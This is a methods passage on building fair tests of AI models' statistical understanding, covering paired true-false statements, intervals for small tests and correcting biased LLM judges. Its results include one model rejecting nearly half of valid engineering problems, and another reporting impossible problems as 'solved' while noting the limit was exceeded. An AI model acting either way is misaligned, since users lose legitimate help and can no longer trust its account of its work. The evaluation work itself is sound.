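An assistant that answers "false" to everything would score 100% on the 25 misreadings that Greenland and colleagues listed, because all 25 are false. It would also beat most of the German statistics teachers who took Oakes's questionnaire. Real models are less crude, but a general tendency to doubt statements can raise their scores too.

### True and false twins

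Each false statement should therefore be paired with a true one worded as similarly as possible. The two pairs below, about Drug A, assume that the tests are two-sided and that the trials' other assumptions hold.

| Trial | False | True |
|---|---|---|
| 500 patients per group, p = 0.011 | Given a difference of 8 points or more, there is a 1.1% chance that the drugs are equally good. | Given that the drugs are equally good, there is a 1.1% chance of a difference of 8 points or more. |
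| 200 patients per group, p = 0.11 | This trial shows that the drugs are equally good. | This trial leaves open whether the drugs are equally good. |

The sentences about the larger trial use nearly the same words in a different order, so an assistant has to know what the probability is conditional on. In the pair about the smaller trial, the cautious sentence is the true one. If that were so in every pair, an assistant could score well by accepting whatever sounds careful. The list therefore also needs cautious sentences that are false, such as "Nobody can tell from this trial which group of patients recovered more often", which is false because the recovery rates were 52% and 44%.

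The examiner then counts *hits*, false statements that the assistant calls false, and *false alarms*, true statements that it calls false. An assistant that always answers "false" has a rate of 100% for both. The useful figure is the hit rate minus the false alarm rate, which is zero for this assistant.

García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana added true statements to their survey, which exposed guessing in the same way. Their first-year students accepted true and false statements equally often, about 65% of the time. The researchers also recommend offering "I don't know" as an answer. Testers should also give an assistant paired statements in separate chats, since an assistant that sees both can tell that one is probably false.

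The best recent example of this design is Yang and Wang's (2026) *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, a follow-up to their earlier test of impossible engineering problems. They used two independent methods to calculate the load above which a steel beam collapses and the speed above which a spinning turbine disk bursts, then wrote problems with loads and speeds just below or above those limits. Here are four of the 12 models they tested in October 2026.

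| Model | Impossible problems rejected (of 38) | Valid problems rejected (of 38) | Valid problems solved (of 38) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38 | 0 | 38 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 29 | 18 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 19 | 0 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10 | 0 | 38 |

If the test had contained only impossible problems, Luna would have scored well above Haiku 5.5. But Luna also rejected nearly half of the valid problems.

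Yang and Wang also checked whether surface features could reveal the answer. In their earlier set of 30 pairs, the size of the stated load or speed was almost enough by itself to identify the impossible problems, scoring 0.94 to 1.00 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. In the new set, it scored 0.48 to 0.57. Anyone writing statements about p-values should run the same check on sentence length and on words such as "proves" and "may".

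### How little a short list proves

When Weise and colleagues gave GPT-4 some context, it rejected 25 of 26 misreadings, or 96%. The usual shortcut for a 95% confidence interval gives 89% to 104%, which is impossible. For small pass-or-fail tests, Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends the Wilson interval. It contains every true success rate π that satisfies

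|25/26 − π| ≤ 1.96 × √(π(1 − π) / 26).

The model's 96% score on the 26 statements has an interval of about 81% to 99%. At 81%, the model would accept nearly one misreading in five. The true uncertainty is wider, because the calculation treats the statements as a random sample of users' mistakes, but experts chose them. With 240 correct out of 250, the score would still be 96%, but the interval would be 93% to 98%.

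Short lists are even worse for comparing assistants. If one assistant scores 25 and another 22 on the same 26 statements, they may disagree on as few as three. If the assistants are equally good, each disagreement is like a coin toss, and three tosses all land the same way one time in four. So the p-value is at least 0.25. In Arawjo's example with eight prompts and a 20-question test, picking the prompt with the highest score meant picking an inferior one 43% of the time.

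### Repeated runs are not new questions

An examiner should ask each question several times, because a model's answers vary. The repeats measure how consistently the assistant answers that question, but they do not increase the number of questions tested, just as weighing one patient 100 times does not increase the number of patients in a trial.

Suppose an examiner puts the 26 statements to a model 100 times each, and the model gets the same one wrong every time. It has answered 2,500 of 2,600 correctly, and an interval that treats the answers as separate runs from 95% to 97%. But the examiner has learned only that the model fails one statement in 26, and the interval should still be 81% to 99%. A standard formula gives the number of independent answers that the repeats are worth:

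(questions × runs) / (1 + (runs − 1) × r),

where r is the correlation between answers to the same question. If r = 1, the 2,600 answers are worth 26. If r = 0.5, they are worth about 51.

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tests how six models judge authors' ages. Its 3,225 answers came from only 1,075 sessions, so it avoids p-values that treat every answer as independent.

Answers from many users can cluster in the same way. Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025), in *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?*, examined 2,389 comments that GPT-4 wrote on 70 students' mock statistics exams in Munich in January 2024. The exam covered topics such as averages, correlation and regression, but not p-values. GPT-4 was given the correct answers, but 167 of its comments (7%) contained errors. At least 64 of these came from two of the 38 exercises. In one, GPT-4 repeatedly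 took numbers from the wrong table. In the other, it misread a yes-or-no variable for whether a household had children as the number of children. Without those two exercises, the error rate would have been under 5%, so the 7% depends heavily on which exercises the exam contained.

### Marking an explanation

An assistant can correctly answer "false" and still give a wrong explanation, so the examiner should ask for the explanation and mark it against a rubric, a list of criteria written before anyone reads the answers. The rubric below is for the doctor's question about whether p = 0.11 means an 11% chance that the drugs are equal. It is applied to the two invented replies from earlier, the sound one and the flawed one, which called the p-value the probability that the difference arose by chance.

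| Criterion | Flawed reply | Sound reply |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects the 11% reading | Yes | Yes |
| Defines the p-value correctly | No | Yes |
| Gives the direction and size of the difference | No | Yes |
| Treats the result as inconclusive | No | Yes |
| Interprets the interval correctly | No | Yes |

The examiner should also report each kind of error separately, because an average doesn't show which errors occurred. Telling a doctor that the trial found no difference is a much more serious error than leaving out the recovery rates.

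Staudt used a finer scale in the Swiss study of scooters and knee pain, from A for a criterion that a model applied correctly to G for one that it ignored. It has separate grades for a new mistake and for one that follows from an earlier mistake, so a model that miscounts the children doesn't lose the same marks at every later step. A rubric should also check that the numbers in an explanation match the source, which Staudt did not require for the interpretation grade.

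At least two statisticians should mark each answer independently, without knowing which assistant wrote it. Herklotz and colleagues had one author read all 2,389 comments and another check only the ones the first had flagged. The second author's check led to five changes, but it could not have found errors that the first had missed.

Marking like this is slow. McGee and colleagues left the 17 written questions in their exams for a later study because people would have had to grade them.

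### Checking an LLM judge

With thousands of explanations to mark, most researchers will use an LLM judge. They usually show that the judge agrees with people on a sample of answers and then analyse its marks as if people had given them. Arawjo shows that this can produce false findings even when agreement is very high.

Suppose two assistants each explain 1,000 results, and statisticians would pass 80% of the explanations from each. The judge agrees with the statisticians on every explanation from the first assistant. The second assistant writes longer explanations, and the judge is biased toward length, so the judge passes a quarter of the ones the statisticians would fail. The judge still agrees with the statisticians on 97.5% of all the explanations. But it passes 85% of the second assistant's explanations instead of 80%, and the difference between the two assistants has a p-value of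 0.003.

In Arawjo's simulations of judges marking on a five-point scale, false findings were most likely when agreement with people was between 0.80 and 0.90, a level researchers often call "almost perfect". A likely reason is that an erratic judge's inconsistency obscures all differences, including those created by its own bias, so the bias is easier to mistake for a real effect when the judge is consistent.

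The remedy is to have statisticians mark a random sample of each assistant's answers and use it to correct the judge:

corrected score = judge's average on all answers + average of (statisticians' mark − judge's mark) on the sample.

For the second assistant this gives 85% − 5% = 80%, if the sample reflects the judge's errors accurately. The method, called prediction-powered inference, also widens the confidence interval to account for the sample's size. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human-marked answers per assistant, and never fewer than 15. Even a sample of 30 can miss rare errors. The judge is wrong about one in 20 of the second assistant's answers, so a sample of 30 would contain none of these errors 21% of the time.

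If researchers adjust the judge's prompt, they must use different answers for this than for the correction. Otherwise the judge will look more accurate than it is, for the same reason that p-hacking makes results look stronger.

Yang and Wang checked their own marking with a second model. They wrote a rule that sorted replies by whether they admitted that a problem was impossible, then had a model from another family sort a sample without seeing the rule's results. The two agreed on 83 of 94 replies. Yang and Wang had set a minimum of 85% agreement for two key categories, and agreement in one was 32 of 38, or 84%, which they reported as a partial failure. Two models can make the same mistake, though, and no person checked either set of results. With p-values, a judge that learned from textbooks may accept the wrong definition, "the probability that the difference arose by chance". Examiners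 can test for this by giving the judge pairs of explanations that differ only in one planted error.

### Questions with more than one right answer

Staudt's study has a good example of an answer key that is too narrow. The three strongest models calculated p = 0.07 for the scooter data, while the software gave 0.12 because it applied Yates's correction, which makes the test more cautious with small tables. Staudt gave all three models a B for this and named the missing correction as the main reason that none of them could replace statistical software. But many statisticians consider the correction too cautious, and the software can run the test without it. For the larger Drug A trial, the same correction would raise the p-value from 0.011 to 0.014. A fairer key would accept either value from a model that names its method.

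Herklotz and colleagues found that GPT-4 made a similar mistake when marking students' work. Ten students correctly wrote that each extra euro of household income was associated with 0.3021 euros more holiday spending, but GPT-4 marked them wrong because the sample answer gave 30 cents.

Some answer keys are wrong. McGee and colleagues reviewed every multiple-choice question on which at most one of the 15 models' answers matched the key, and found two errors in the key to a high-school exam. This check takes little effort, but it only finds errors that the models don't share. If the examiner wrongly reads p = 0.011 as a 1.1% chance that the drugs are equal, and the models give the same answer, the check won't flag the question.

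Vague questions make answers hard to score, even with a careful answer key. Lytsy and colleagues criticise a survey that asked whether p < 0.05 is "one indication that the results are important", since a thoughtful person could answer either way. They also dispute McShane and Gal's question about which group did better, arguing that in a randomised experiment a reader may think it is about the treatment's effect on those patients, to which the p-value is relevant. Asking "Which group had the higher recovery rate?" avoids this ambiguity.

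Before the test, statisticians from each school described earlier should answer every question. The questions they agree on can count toward the main score. The others, such as whether a reader can be "95% confident" that the true value lies in an interval, are still useful for checking consistency, because an assistant that rejects an interpretation in one chat should not rely on it in the next.

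### Moving the p-value and nothing else

To test for dichotomania, McShane and colleagues changed only the p-value in a short description. In a full abstract, this would make the p-value inconsistent with the other numbers, because the recovery rates and the number of patients determine it. The examiner can instead change the number of patients and keep the recovery rates at exactly 52% and 44% in every trial.

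| Patients per group | Recovered on A and B | p-value | 95% confidence interval (points) | Bits against no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 182, 154 | 0.034 | 0.6 to 15.4 | 4.9 |
| 325 | 169, 143 | 0.041 | 0.3 to 15.7 | 4.6 |
| 300 | 156, 132 | 0.049 | 0.0 to 16.0 | 4.3 |
| 275 | 143, 121 | 0.060 | −0.3 to 16.3 | 4.1 |
| 250 | 130, 110 | 0.072 | −0.7 to 16.7 | 3.8 |

Each step down the table removes a little under 0.3 bits of evidence, including the step where the p-value crosses 0.05. An assistant that responds to the evidence should become slightly more cautious at each step. If its conclusions change much more between 300 and 275 patients than between any other neighbouring rows, it is responding to the 0.05 threshold. The examiner should repeat the exercise with several different trials, because all the rows from one trial count as a single test question.

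Nothing about a drug changes at p = 0.05, but in other subjects a sudden change in an assistant's answers can be correct. A beam, for example, collapses at a particular load. On one set of beams, Claude Fable 5.1 rejected none of the six problems with loads 0.03% above the collapse point and all six with loads 0.1% above it, so its only fault was being slightly too lenient.

### Inside a longer task

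Yang and Wang wrote 40 new impossible problems and asked Opus 5 only whether each load or speed was achievable. It rejected all 40, with no false alarms. When they asked for a full set of engineering answers to the same problems, it accepted 21. In ten of those 21 replies, it wrote that the load or speed was beyond the limit but still reported the problem as "solved". A tester who asked only the direct question would have missed these errors.

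For Drug A, the examiner could use the earlier request for a patient leaflet, which misreads a p-value. A second version would replace the misreading with a correct remark. The graders would record whether the leaflet repeats the error, whether the reply corrects it where the user will notice, and whether the assistant wrongly objects to the correct remark. The last check would detect an assistant that objects to everything.

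Requests that contain a mistake should make up a large part of the test. In the Munich exam, about 11% of GPT-4's comments on wrong answers contained errors, compared with under 3% of its comments on right ones, so the students who most needed a good explanation were less likely to get one.

Small changes in wording can also change the result. When Yang and Wang reworded the rule for declining a problem, Opus 5 rejected 10 of 20 impossible beam problems instead of 3. Seven verdicts changed for the better and none for the worse, so p = 2 × (1/2)⁷ ≈ 0.016. Asking for a separate verdict on each quantity raised the total to 14, but on new problems that format had no consistent advantage over a single verdict. A company that adjusts an assistant's standing instructions until it passes a test therefore needs fresh questions to find out whether the assistant has improved. Results also vary from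 day to day. With the original wording, Opus 5 rejected 3 of the 20 problems on one day and none on the next, so researchers should run the versions they are comparing at the same time.

### What the reader believes afterwards

An explanation can satisfy every criterion in a rubric and still mislead its reader, and satisfaction ratings won't reveal this. Of the Munich students who rated GPT-4's comments, 93% found them useful, which is reasonable when most of the comments were right. But Herklotz and colleagues worry most about fluent, wrong explanations, whose errors a first-year student is unlikely to notice.

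A better method is to question readers about the result itself. Eisenhut and colleagues did this with medical students, but every statement they tested was false, so an abstract that only made students more suspicious would have seemed to improve their understanding. Tests of readers, like tests of models, need matched pairs of true and false statements.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) shows why a two-sided measure is useful. People judged whether a model's answers were correct after seeing either the answer alone or the answer with some kind of explanation. Each percentage in the study comes from about 100 judgments.

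| What people saw | Wrong answers they judged correct | Right answers they judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 54% | 60% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 51% | 66% |
| Full reasoning | 54% | 75% |
| Arguments for the answer | 58% | 74% |
| Arguments for and against | 47% | 68% |

People who saw only the answer could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. Those who saw the full reasoning accepted more right answers but no fewer wrong ones. Those who saw arguments on both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers, but they also accepted fewer right answers than those who saw the full reasoning. Both of these groups accepted right answers 21 points more often than wrong ones. Each acceptance rate has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the study does not settle which format is best.

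For Drug A, an examiner could randomly assign readers to the flawed reply, the sound reply or no explanation. The readers would then judge the twin statements and say whether they would look for more evidence about the drug. About 170 readers per group would give 80% power to detect a rise from 50% to 65% in the share who answer a question correctly. The examiner needs the group without an explanation to tell whether an explanation left readers worse off than no explanation.
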